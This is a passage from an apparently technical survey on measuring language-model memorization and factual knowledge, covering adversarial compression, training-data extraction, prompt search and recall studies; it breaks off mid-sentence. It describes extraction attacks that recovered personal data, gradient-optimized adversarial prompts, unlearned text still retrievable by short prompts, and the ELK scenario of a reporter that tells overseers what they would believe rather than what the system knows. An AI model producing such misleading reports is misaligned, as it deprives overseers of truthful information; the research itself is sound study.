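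In factual probing, then, finding a prompt that produces the right answer is very little evidence that the model already knew the fact. Ten tokens can easily specify a one-token answer, and a trained vector can hold more than a thousand tokens of text. A ten-token prompt is less likely to have supplied a passage of several hundred tokens, because it is too short to contain the passage.

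## Judging memory by the length of the shortest prompt

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, test memorization by searching for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given training text. They count the text as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the text, reasoning that a short prompt can't contain a much longer text. Under an older definition, a model has memorized a text if any prompt makes the model produce it.

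### When any prompt counts

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) gave the older definition in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, a study of privacy. They selected 1,800 samples of GPT-2's output that looked memorized and found that more than 600 were verbatim passages from its training data. One contained a person's name, address and phone number. They defined what GPT-2 "knew" in such cases by borrowing loosely from the theory of interactive proofs. Under their definition, a model knows a string if someone can extract it by interacting with the model. Formally, the model knows a string s if there is some prefix c after which s is the most probable continuation of its length.

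Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their definition would count any sentence as known, because many models will obey the instruction "Repeat the following sentence". Banning that instruction doesn't help much, because a prompt could instead give the sentence in capitals and ask for it in lower case. They avoided the problem in practice by using only short prefixes.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, used a similar definition but added the condition that the person who constructs the prompt must not have access to the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues object that the prompt could still include the whole text. The condition stops people from copying from the training set, but they can easily find a famous speech or a list of birthplaces elsewhere. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024),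 in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, a survey that now covers work up to December 2025, still use the unrestricted definition as their standard meaning of memorization, while noting that it doesn't limit the prompt's length.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested the "some prompt exists" condition by asking OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model with public training data, to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 3,000 from articles that appeared later. It repeated 70.1% of the first group exactly and 70.6% of the second. All the passages it repeated meet the condition, but the model can't have memorized the newer ones, so meeting the condition doesn't show that a passage was memorized.

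### Comparing the two lengths

The repair is to charge for the prompt. For a model M and a text y, the adversarial compression ratio is

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

where |y| is the number of tokens in the text and x* is the shortest prompt for which M's output is exactly y. The model always picks its most probable next token, so each prompt has one output. A prompt that quotes the text and asks for a repetition is longer than the text, so its ratio is below 1. Schwarzschild and colleagues count a text as memorized when the ratio is above 1.

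In the paper's opening example, the four-token prompt "urgesTOBE quote!" makes a model produce "To be or not to be, that is the question." The line has 12 tokens, so the ratio of output length to prompt length is 3.

The definition resembles Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how much information a string contains by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Here the language model corresponds to the computer and the prompt to the program. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly in general. Finding the shortest prompt is also impractical, so Schwarzschild and colleagues approximate it.

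MiniPrompt starts with five random tokens and improves them with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a descendant of AutoPrompt's search. If the prompt produces the target text, the next attempt uses one token fewer. If 200 steps don't find a prompt that works, the next attempt uses five more tokens and somewhat more steps. The procedure ends when the next length to try is one it has already settled.

Suppose the target has 17 tokens. The search fails with five tokens, succeeds with ten, succeeds with nine and fails with eight. The next length would be 13, but trying it is unnecessary because nine already works. The ratio is therefore 17/9, or about 1.9.

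An eight-token prompt may still exist in this example, since the process ended after one failed search. The method therefore finds only an upper bound on the length of the shortest prompt, so the reported ratio is a lower bound on the true one. A text may fail the test because the search was too weak. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the tests with a search that used random token swaps instead of gradients. It was slightly worse at finding short prompts, but the differences between kinds of text were the same.

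### Quotes, news and random strings

They checked the ratio on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. The table shows how many texts of each kind had a prompt shorter than the text itself, for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

| Text | Share with a shorter prompt | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 strings of 3 to 17 random tokens | 0% | below 1 |
| News sentences from after the training | 0% | below 1 |
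| 100 famous quotes | 47% | 1.17 |
| The same quotes, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 11% | 0.68 |

Wikipedia sentences from the training data fell between the news and the quotes in compressibility. Larger Pythia models could compress more of the quotes, which matches earlier findings that larger models memorize more.

The zero for random strings is less impressive than it looks, because a simple count, which is not in the study, nearly guarantees it. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^n strings of n tokens but only about V^(n−1) shorter prompts, and each prompt has a single output. So at most about one string in V can have a shorter prompt that produces it. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance that any of 100 random strings has such a prompt is at most about 1 in 500. This holds for any model, including one with random weights.

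The news sentences are a better test because ordinary English makes up a tiny part of all possible strings, so the counting argument allows every English sentence to have a short prompt. None of the news sentences had one, which suggests that Pythia couldn't reconstruct ordinary prose from a few hints.

The share of quotes that passed fell from 47% to 11% when they were paraphrased, which Schwarzschild and colleagues read as a sign that the ratio measures memory for exact wording. But ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases, so most of them were probably not in Pythia's training data, and 11 still passed. Some may have been so close to the original that remembering the original was nearly enough, and others may be false positives. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the statement that the test never compressed text from outside the training data.

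### Short prompts for text that nobody memorized

A chat model can respond to "count from 1 to 1000" with the whole sequence. The ratio of output length to prompt length is enormous, but the model needn't have memorized the sequence as a text, because it can work out each number from the one before. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention this case in a footnote and set it aside as a gray area, since they are mainly interested in creative works.

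Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that judging memory by prompt length has a general flaw. A model that has learned to add can answer a sum it has never seen, and limiting the prompt's length doesn't distinguish this from memory. The same problem arises with prose that follows a pattern. One Wikipedia sentence that passed the Pythia test is "The Burton is a historic apartment building located at Indianapolis, Indiana." Wikipedia introduces many old buildings in almost the same words, so a model that knew this pattern would need little more than the name and the city to produce the sentence.

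Cooper and colleagues found a more direct counterexample, though they had to loosen the test first. The released program checks a prompt by showing the model the correct preceding tokens at every step. In exact arithmetic, this is equivalent to letting the model generate text on its own. But the search stops at the first prompt that barely works, so tiny rounding differences can change a token. In 11 of 16 runs on two versions of Llama 2 13B, the program marked the final prompt as successful even though it did not produce the text.

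They therefore accepted a prompt if the geometric mean of the target tokens' probabilities was at least 90%. Under this rule, a line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", had a ratio above 1 (1.21), as expected. But so did a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training. The search found a 22-token prompt for its 23 tokens, a ratio of 1.05.

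The looser rule weakens this result somewhat. If each of 23 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole remark has a probability of only about 9% (0.9^23), so the model might usually write something else. A single remark that passes by one token also can't show how often unseen text would pass. Still, the Gretzky line met the same rule with only a slightly higher ratio, and a reader who saw both ratios without the dates would probably call both texts memorized.

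The prompts themselves give part of the explanation. The one for Brunson's remark includes "allowed", "worst", "think" and "possible scenario", all of which occur in the remark. Even the four-token prompt for Hamlet's line contains "TOBE". Nothing in the search discourages this. Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for every token of the target that the prompt reuses, so that the denominator becomes

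|x*| + λ × (number of reused tokens)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. They haven't tested this version. It would lower Brunson's ratio, perhaps to below 1, and leave Gretzky's alone, because that prompt shares no words with the quote.

I think the deeper reason a ratio of 1 is a low bar is that a prompt token can carry more information than a token of prose. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a freely chosen token can carry about 15 bits, and 22 of them can carry 330. A good model can predict much of an English sentence from the preceding words. If specifying the rest takes an average of 4 bits per token (an illustrative figure), 23 tokens of prose need 92 bits, less than a third of what the prompt can carry. Unseen prose mostly fails the test because models use the prompt's capacity inefficiently, and better models may use it more efficiently.

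### Comparisons with unseen text

Schwarzschild and colleagues allow for a stricter threshold, such as requiring a better ratio than an ordinary compression program achieves on the same text. Far fewer texts then count as memorized. However, a compression program contains much less information about English than a language model does, so this threshold only partly corrects for predictable text.

Morris and colleagues give up on prompt length and measure memorization in bits, using a second model for comparison. The reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more data, stands for what any good model could predict. The memorized part of a text x is roughly

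log₂ P(x | model) − log₂ P(x | reference)

or zero if that is negative. A sum such as 2 + 2 = 4 scores nothing, because the reference predicts it equally well. In an experiment with random bit strings, where there is nothing general to learn, they found that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Cooper and colleagues keep the original model and compare texts instead. They run exactly the same procedure on similar texts that the model can't have seen, and claim memorization only if a text scores higher than those do. With N unseen texts as controls, the relevant figure for a text s is

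p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

A small value means that unseen text rarely scores as well. Anything that raises the scores of both groups, such as copying from the prompt, also raises the score needed for a small value, so the method needs no special rule against prompts like "repeat this sentence".

One test used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 later ones. The model saw the first 50 tokens of each passage and generated a continuation. It reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the unseen ones. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. A short correct output is therefore much weaker evidence of memory than a long one, which is a problem for factual probes because their output is usually a single word.

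The comparison can also reveal memory that would not show up in ordinary outputs. Cooper and colleagues compared Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with a novel that Brown published after Llama 3.1 had finished training. They found that 68.5% of the older book lay in passages to which the 70-billion-parameter Llama gave a higher probability than to any comparable passage in the new one. Only 12.3% of the older book would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. They prompted the model with the 50 tokens before each passage and did not use optimized prompts.

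Because of the problems with prompts, Morris and colleagues concluded that producing a text is not necessarily a sign of memorization. Cooper and colleagues think this conclusion goes too far, and that an output is good evidence of memorization once somebody has run the right comparison. The two positions are fairly close, since both require a baseline for what a model could predict without having memorized the text. Schwarzschild and colleagues had a baseline in their Pythia experiments but did not repeat it when they moved to other models.

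One of those later experiments used the ratio to look for memories that ordinary questions don't bring out. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small open model, on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps, it could no longer complete any of the answers it was trained to forget exactly, but prompts shorter than the answers still produced many of them word for word. *Obliviate* (2025), which presents a method for stopping models from reciting protected text, uses the ratio similarly on the first five sentences of *Harry Potter*.

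Searching for the shortest prompt is attractive for factual probing because it can recover answers after ordinary completion has failed. But the invented answers follow simple patterns, such as stating the professions of an author's parents. Without a test on answers about authors the model had never encountered, it is hard to tell how many of the short prompts retrieved a memorized answer and how many supplied enough information to produce an easy sentence.

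### Answers that the prompt partly contains

Email addresses and phone numbers are closer to LAMA's facts than famous quotes are, since each belongs to one person and is short. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three multilingual models on them in 32 languages. They gave each model the 100 tokens that came before an address or number in its training data. To see how much of the answer s was already in the prompt p, they calculated

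c(s, p) = (length of the longest string that s and p share) / (length of s)

with some adjustments for the format of addresses and numbers. If the prompt contains "jane.smith" and the answer is "jane.smith@example.org", the overlap is 10 characters out of 22, or 0.45.

| mGPT3-13B | Correct answers | Share correct | Average overlap when correct | Average overlap when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
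| Email addresses | 527 | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Phone numbers | 118 | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |

When Luo and colleagues kept only the cases with an overlap below 0.5, the share of correct email addresses fell to almost zero. For phone numbers, the correct answers came almost entirely from prompts that already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number that differed from the phone number by one or two digits. They conclude that most reported leaks of this kind reflect cues in the prompt.

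Like the filters behind LAMA-UHN, their filter can discard an answer that the model has memorized if that answer is also easy to guess. It also checks only the surface form of words, so a prompt containing "consecrated" would pass as nearly free of cues for "bishop" because the two words share few letters. Searched prompts need a measure of how much the prompt can contribute, instead of a search for the answer in its text.

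### Counting bits for facts

The accounting that follows extends an idea from Schwarzschild and colleagues, who did not apply their ratio to facts. It is not a result from the literature.

The ratio of answer length to prompt length is useless for a single LAMA fact. The answer is one token long and the prompt has at least one token, so the ratio can never exceed 1, however well the model knows the fact. A sensible measure has to compare the length of one prompt with the combined length of all the answers it helps to produce.

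The main LAMA studies use a vocabulary of about 29,000 tokens, so a five-token prompt can carry at most about 74 bits, or 14.8 per token. Morris and colleagues' estimate implies that a GPT-style model could store that much in about 20 parameters.

Favoring a common answer such as "Antarctica" takes only one token's worth of information. Storing individual facts takes much more. For a relation with 1,000 facts, each stored fact needs about 10 bits to identify the subject and 15 to give its answer. After encoding a default answer, an ideally efficient five-token prompt would have room for about two exceptions.

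This puts a firm limit on how much information AutoPrompt's prompts could have supplied. In the relation that covers the capitals of 702 places, its five-token prompt led BERT to about 400 correct answers, nearly all different. A list of 400 freely chosen tokens would take about 5,900 bits, or 80 times what the prompt can hold. Nearly all of that information must have come from BERT or from the subjects' names, as with Sarajevo Canton, whose capital is Sarajevo. In the relations for musical genre and positions held, however, one word in each accounts for almost every correct answer, and the prompt had ample room to supply it.

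The bit count also limits how far a searched prompt can exploit luck. A search that tries enough prompts will find one that happens to suit its training facts. If those n facts are a random sample, then with 95% confidence, no prompt of L tokens scores higher on them than on new facts from the same source by more than

√((L × ln V + 3) / 2n)

where V is the size of the vocabulary. This is a standard result about choosing from a finite list, here the list of V^L possible prompts. For five tokens and 1,000 facts, the limit is 16.5 percentage points. For 100 facts it is 52 points, and for ten facts it exceeds 100, which means that the formula rules out nothing.

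Real gaps should usually be much smaller than this worst case. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) reports that even simple limits of this kind come close to the true error for discrete prompts found by search to classify images. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that these limits become useless when examples are scarce, because the number of possible prompts grows so fast with their length. Yu and colleagues prove that once prompts can be about as long as the set of examples, success on those examples may not carry over to new ones.

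The bit count alone cannot rule out that a soft prompt has stored some of its training answers. OptiPrompt's five vectors contain 123,000 bits, and with 800 training facts the formula gives a limit of more than 700 points. The usable part of those bits is much smaller but, judging by the recitation experiments, still far larger than 74 bits.

Testing on held-out facts can rule out the possibility that the prompt stores the training answers, because a list of where 800 people were born doesn't help with other people. It can't rule out that the prompt relies on regularities in the training facts, which were enough for soft prompts to score about 20% on networks with random weights. This doesn't show up as an error under either the formula or the held-out test, because the prompt does perform well on new facts.

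### One prompt for all facts or one for each

So far, the prompt for a relation was the same for every fact in the test, and the researchers fixed it before checking any of the test answers. The accounting changes completely if they may pick a different prompt for each fact after seeing its answer. For 1,000 facts, the choice of prompts can carry the following amounts of information about the answers:

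| Choice of prompts | Total | Per fact |
|---|---|---|
| One five-token prompt for all facts | 74 bits | 0.07 bits |
| For each fact, whichever of 40 fixed prompts works | 5,300 bits | 5.3 bits |
| A new five-token prompt for each fact | 74,000 bits | 74 bits |

Specifying an arbitrary one-token answer takes 14.8 bits. A prompt shared across many facts supplies less than a hundredth of that per fact, so it can't contain many separate answers. A separate prompt for each fact can hold five times as many bits as the answer requires, so a score based on such prompts would be weak evidence of what the model knows.

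The middle row corresponds to the any-prompt score from the LPAQA study. Picking one of 40 prompts while knowing the answer supplies up to log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits. That is too little to specify an arbitrary word in the vocabulary but enough to choose among 40 likely ones, such as the common native languages. The actual contribution is smaller because different prompts often produce the same answer.

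Prompts can count as shared even when a fixed rule builds a different one for each subject, for instance by adding examples about similar subjects, as long as the rule never uses the answer to the question being tested. What the prompts can contribute then depends on the rule and the set of examples it draws on, which stay the same for the whole test. The examples may still reveal a lot about the answer, as when "Nantmor is a village" precedes a question about another village.

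It also matters when the prompt is chosen. Suppose somebody tries 1,000 shared prompts on the test facts and reports the best one. The choice supplies only about 10 bits of information, which hardly matters in a test of 1,000 facts but could matter a great deal in a test of five. Fixing the prompt before anyone looks at the test answers makes this calculation unnecessary.

### Questions whose answers the examiner already has

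Any search that scores prompts by the model's answers needs an answer key, so researchers can select prompts only on questions they can already answer. The most interesting use, however, would be to find out what a model knows about other questions.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, describes a more general form of this problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action. A thief might replace the picture on the camera, and the system might predict this correctly, so in some sense it would "know" that the diamond was gone even though the picture looked fine. The task is to train an add-on, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

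People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on those cases. One translates what the system has worked out into human terms. The other predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that answer. The two differ only when the video would fool a person, and nobody has reliable training answers for those cases.

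One searched prompt might make the model give the answer its stored knowledge supports, while another might make it give the answer that usually appears in databases like Wikidata. Both could score equally well on every fact in the answer key, including the held-out ones, but disagree about a person Wikidata doesn't cover.

If the answer key contains systematic mistakes, the search will select the wrong prompt. For example, if a database lists the largest city as the capital for a group of countries, a prompt that makes the model name the largest city will score higher than one that makes it name the true capital. Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that human errors favor the reporter that imitates people.

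A tight limit on the prompt's length may not help, because the prompt can be far too short to describe how people form beliefs or what databases contain, as 74 bits are, and still make the model draw on what it has learned about them. Christiano and colleagues note that a system that predicts the world well probably already includes a good model of human behavior, which the reporter could reuse. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so a few tokens may be enough to select "what a reference work would state here", just as a few tokens can select a language or a style. Christiano and colleagues also find that penalizing complicated reporters in general could backfire, because imitating a person may be simpler than translating everything the system has worked out.

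The analogy has limits. ARC was mainly concerned with future systems that understand things no person does, and it looked for a method that would work even in the worst case. BERT's facts about birthplaces all come from text that people wrote, and a researcher who doubts an answer can usually look it up.

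## Finding unrecalled facts in the models of 2025 and 2026

Recent chat models can answer ordinary questions, so measuring their knowledge no longer depends on one template per relation. They still get some facts wrong that they appear to have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) estimate that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have stored 95% to 98% of the facts in a test drawn from Wikipedia, but can't recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they have to answer immediately. Early prompt researchers suspected that BERT also stored facts it failed to recall, but Calderon and colleagues reached their estimate without searching for prompts.

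### Every wording instead of any wording

The any-prompt score from the LPAQA study counted a fact if at least one prompt produced it. The opposite rule counts a fact only if every prompt does. For each prompt t in a fixed set,

A(every prompt) ≤ A(t) ≤ A(any prompt)

Adding a prompt to the set can only raise the any-prompt score and lower the every-prompt score. A prompt that makes BERT answer "bishop" for everybody may raise A(t) and the any-prompt score, but it can't raise the every-prompt score, because all the other prompts still have to produce the right answer. Luck also matters much less for the every-prompt score, since a guess with a 5% chance of being right succeeds on four independent tries only about once in 160,000.

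The rule goes back to Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They collected 328 prompts for 38 of LAMA's relations, starting from LAMA's templates and the LPAQA prompts that were true paraphrases of them. A consistent model should predict the same channel after "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". They restricted the answers to objects that occur in the relation, which makes the scores higher than the usual LAMA scores.

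| | LAMA's prompt | At least one prompt | Every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.8% | 63.0% | 27.0% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 65.7% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 60.1% | 22.5% |
| Always the most frequent object | 23.1% | 23.2% | 23.1% |

BERT-large got more than a third of the facts right with some ordinary phrasings and wrong with others. It was somewhat more consistent where it had the knowledge. Two prompts agreed 65.2% of the time on facts that at least one prompt got right, and 48.1% of the time on the rest.

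In the last row, a system that ignores the subject and always gives the most frequent object is perfectly consistent and beats RoBERTa-large on the strictest score. Requiring many wordings removes the advantage of one lucky or biased prompt, but it doesn't correct for a default answer that all the wordings share.

### Storing a fact and recalling it

Calderon and colleagues use both rules, one for storage and the other for recall. Their test has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. One is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test storage, which they call encoding, they give a model the article's text up to where the answer appears, a median of 100 words. In one version the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question after the same text. To test knowledge, they ask four questions without the article. For the Oasis fact, two ask in different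 wordings where the band played its first gig, and two ask the reverse, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

Each model answers every question eight times. If g(q) is the share of gradable answers to question q that are right, then a fact is

encoded if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two tasks with the article

known if g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without it

The reverse questions partly fix the weakness in the consistency test. A model that defaults to "French" could give the same answer to any number of questions about a person's native language, but that default can't help it answer a reverse question that asks for the person's name.

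The study covered 13 models, the newest from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share that a Gemma model had encoded but couldn't recall grew with size, to as much as 40%. Failures of recall account for more than 70% of the facts GPT-5.2 still gets wrong after thinking, and this share is larger for stronger models.

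The reliability of these shares depends on the test for encoding, an any-prompt test with a long prompt. A hundred words about a band may contain clues to the name of a club, but nobody adjusted those words to the answers, and a model gets only two chances. Calderon and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro select answers that a reader couldn't guess from the text. As a rough check on that selection, the smallest Gemma was given the same articles and still failed on 85% of the facts, so the clues alone can't give away many answers to a weak model. A stronger model may infer more from them, and some of the 95% to 98% could be good guesses. Testing models on articles published after their training would show how many are guesses, and Cooper and colleagues used such texts in this way in their work on memorized text.

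The strict definition of knowing also accounts for part of the gap between the two measures. A model that names the club every time but can't name the band does not meet that definition, though a LAMA-style test would have counted the fact as known. GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. When the models only had to choose among four options, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones, so the models seem to have stored the link in a form they can recognize in either direction.

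Rare facts show the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of articles and still encoded 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Its recall of encoded facts fell more, from 84.6% to 63.3%.

By contrast, Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests comparing questions that followed the article closely with more natural ones. The tests compared overall results, so a single answer may still change with the wording, as Kim and colleagues found with smaller models. But if sensible wordings do equally well on average, the main argument for prompt search is much weaker for these models.

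### What thinking recovers

"Thinking" here means writing intermediate text before the answer. With thinking, the share of facts that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro fail to recall falls to 11% or 12%. Across the models built for thinking, it recovers 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

Thinking resembles prompt search in that both put extra text before the answer and raise the score. But in thinking, the model writes the text itself and has no access to the answer key, so the text can't bring in the answer from outside. The model could still work out the answer from other facts or make a better guess.

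Calderon and colleagues give two reasons to believe that thinking mostly helps models recall facts. It recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that failed the encoding test. Models also became more consistent in their right answers, which wouldn't happen if thinking merely produced more varied guesses. The first result favors their view a little too much, because a model that has never stored a fact probably also lacks the related facts it would need to infer it. Still, the questions need no chain of reasoning, and the gains are largest where recall was weakest. Thinking improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points on rare facts and by 11.3 on popular ones.

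### Right answers that a model almost never gives

Calderon and colleagues observe only what a model writes. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge in the network's internal states. They define knowledge of a fact through pairs of candidate answers, each with one right and one wrong answer:

K = (pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score) / (all pairs)

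The score can be external, such as the probability that the model generates the answer or outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state after a question and an answer. If the classifier gives a higher K than every external score, Gekhman and colleagues call the difference hidden knowledge.

They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one from the database if it was not among them. The table shows Gemma's scores for the question of which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine.

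| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right and four wrong candidates make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probabilities order three of these pairs correctly, for a K of 0.375, while the classifier orders all eight correctly. Across all three models and four relations, the classifier beat every outside score. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best outside score, and the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

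For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 samples, but the classifier ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. It isn't obvious how prompting could find such facts unless the prompt makes the model more likely to produce the answer.

As Shin and colleagues had warned, however, a classifier can learn a task by itself, and this one learned from about 2,000 other questions on the same four relations. Gekhman and colleagues chose those relations because they considered them hard to guess, but simple word counts correctly predicted 62% of the manufacturers in LAMA. The Volvo example has a simpler explanation than hidden knowledge. Only the two right answers repeat a word from the question, so a classifier that had learned to favor such overlaps would also get all eight pairs right. The same preference could help with questions about spouses, who often share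 a surname.

The classifier also performed best on authors, which are a better test because a book's title seldom contains its author's name. It had little chance to learn the database's style of naming, because both the right and the wrong answers it trained on came from the model. Some of the 9% may be luck, since a random order would put the right answer first one time in five if there were only four wrong candidates. But 1,000 samples about an obscure book probably yield many more candidates.

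Hidden knowledge of this kind is also hard to use. Choosing the sampled answer that the classifier ranked highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but ensuring that requires already knowing the answer. Calderon and colleagues suspect that models could recall much of what looks like hidden knowledge if the context were closer to the one in which they learned the fact.

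### Training a model to recall

If the facts are there, training might teach a model to recall them without telling it any of the answers. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tried this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs of its own. The model answers a training question five times, with no thinking, and each answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to

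advantage = (reward − average reward of the five) / (their standard deviation)

With one right answer out of five, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4. The right answer gets an advantage of 2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. If all five are right or all five are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question in that round.

The experiments used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, training each one separately on each of four question sets and testing it on other questions. The table compares this training with ordinary fine-tuning, which shows the model the right answers to the same training questions.

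| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B: before | Fine-tuned | Reinforced | Qwen2.5 7B: before | Fine-tuned | Reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% | 62.4% | 69.9% | 49.4% | 51.8% | 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% | 29.5% | 46.4% | 21.4% | 23.7% | 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% | 29.5% | 31.4% | 17.0% | 22.1% | 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

Reinforcement learning changes the network's parameters, so it can add far more new information than a prompt can. Yang and colleagues conclude that it instead gave the models better access to facts they already had. They removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question. Before training, they also drew 128 answers to each test question to see how easily the model could produce the right one. On Natural Questions, training corrected about 52% of the errors when 9 to 16 of the sampled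 answers had been right, and 6% to 13% when none had been.

A model may still be able to produce a right answer even if none appears in 128 samples. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 128 samples about 28% of the time. When Yang and colleagues allowed 256 attempts, the untrained models produced nearly as many right answers as the trained ones.

A learned preference for common answers would produce the same result. Before training, a model asked for somebody's native language would surely say "French" somewhere in 256 attempts. If training made "French" its first choice, the right answer for native French speakers would appear to have moved from the tail of the distribution to the top, even though the model had recalled nothing. The count at 256 attempts is another any-prompt score, so it includes lucky guesses.

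Removing duplicate facts doesn't rule this out. Yang and colleagues deliberately kept test questions that share an answer with a training question but concern a different subject, the same overlap that let prompts score on LAMA. The concern is greatest for PopQA, whose questions come from Wikidata triples, as LAMA's do. Fine-tuning alone achieved 73% to 96% of the gain there, depending on the model. It could have taught the models what kind of answer to give and which answers are common, though not the test facts themselves.

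On Natural Questions, fine-tuning achieved at most 18% of the gain, and for Llama it lowered the score slightly. Its questions are too varied for a few defaults to help much. The improvement also carried over when Yang and colleagues trained on one question set and tested on another, except with SimpleQA. Given both results, better recall is a more likely explanation for at least a good part of the gain.

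Some of the rest may come from how the models phrased their answers. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether answers were right, both in training and in the tests. To check it, the researchers had people mark 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge accepted 45 of the first group and 59 of the second, a gain of 14. The people accepted 56 and 64, a gain of 8. The judge never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected fewer right ones after training, probably because the models had learned to state them more plainly. With samples this small, the difference between the two gains could easily be chance. If it is real, more than a third of the measured improvement came from phrasing.

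Qin and Eisner's split of the facts, in which no test answer appears in training, would help here. A gain on such questions could still come from learning the form of the answers, but not from learning which answers are common.

### Asking with examples alone

Wu and colleagues took the opposite course from prompt search and removed the wording altogether. To ask when Einstein was born, they write

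Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein

and let the model continue. In practice they use 50 example facts, the same for every model. No word in such a prompt can hint at an answer the way "elected" does, and there is no template to tune. What the model has to work out is the relation. Given one example, Llama 2 7B continued the name of the physicist Peter Grünberg with 2007, the year he won the Nobel Prize. Given four, it continued with 1939, the year of his birth. When three of the four examples had false years, it went back to 2007.

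On 12 relations and four open models, this method extracted 61% of the facts, compared with 45% for handwritten prompts. Part of that 16-point lead comes from showing the models what type of answer is wanted. When the models only had to choose among 100 answers of the right type, the method scored 78% and handwritten prompts scored 71%, a lead of 7 points.

Examples can still reveal which answers are common, and 50 examples do so quite well. Wu and colleagues report one of their largest improvements on athletes' positions, from 17% to 43% in the multiple-choice test. On LAMA, always giving the majority answer for that relation scores 41.7%. Even Pythia with 70 million parameters chose the correct answer 33.4% of the time over 50 relations, where random guessing would score 1%. A model that small may have stored some of these facts, but it seems unlikely to have stored a third of them.

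For birth years, the method can be checked by adding invented people to the list. Wu and colleagues gave Mistral 7B a list of 200 Nobel laureates and their birth years, with 40 of the entries replaced by invented people. The model gave the real laureates' years an average probability of about 85% once the list was long enough, and the invented people's years a probability near zero. The examples had taught it to supply a year but not which one, so the only plausible source of the real laureates' years is recall from the parameters.

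Wu and colleagues also point out a limit of such a test. A model that completes "France Paris Spain Madrid Germany" with "Berlin" has linked Berlin to Germany in the same way as Paris to France, but the test doesn't show whether the model connects this link with the word "capital", which a user's question would normally contain.

### One fixed prompt for 201 models

A researcher can also give up on finding good prompts and ask every model in the same way. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put 1,400 questions of seven levels of difficulty to 201 models, with one fixed set of instructions and one attempt per question. The aim was to estimate how many parameters the closed models have, on the theory that obscure facts take up space that no clever training can save. For 93 open models of known size, accuracy rises by 15.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Solving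 the fitted line for size gives

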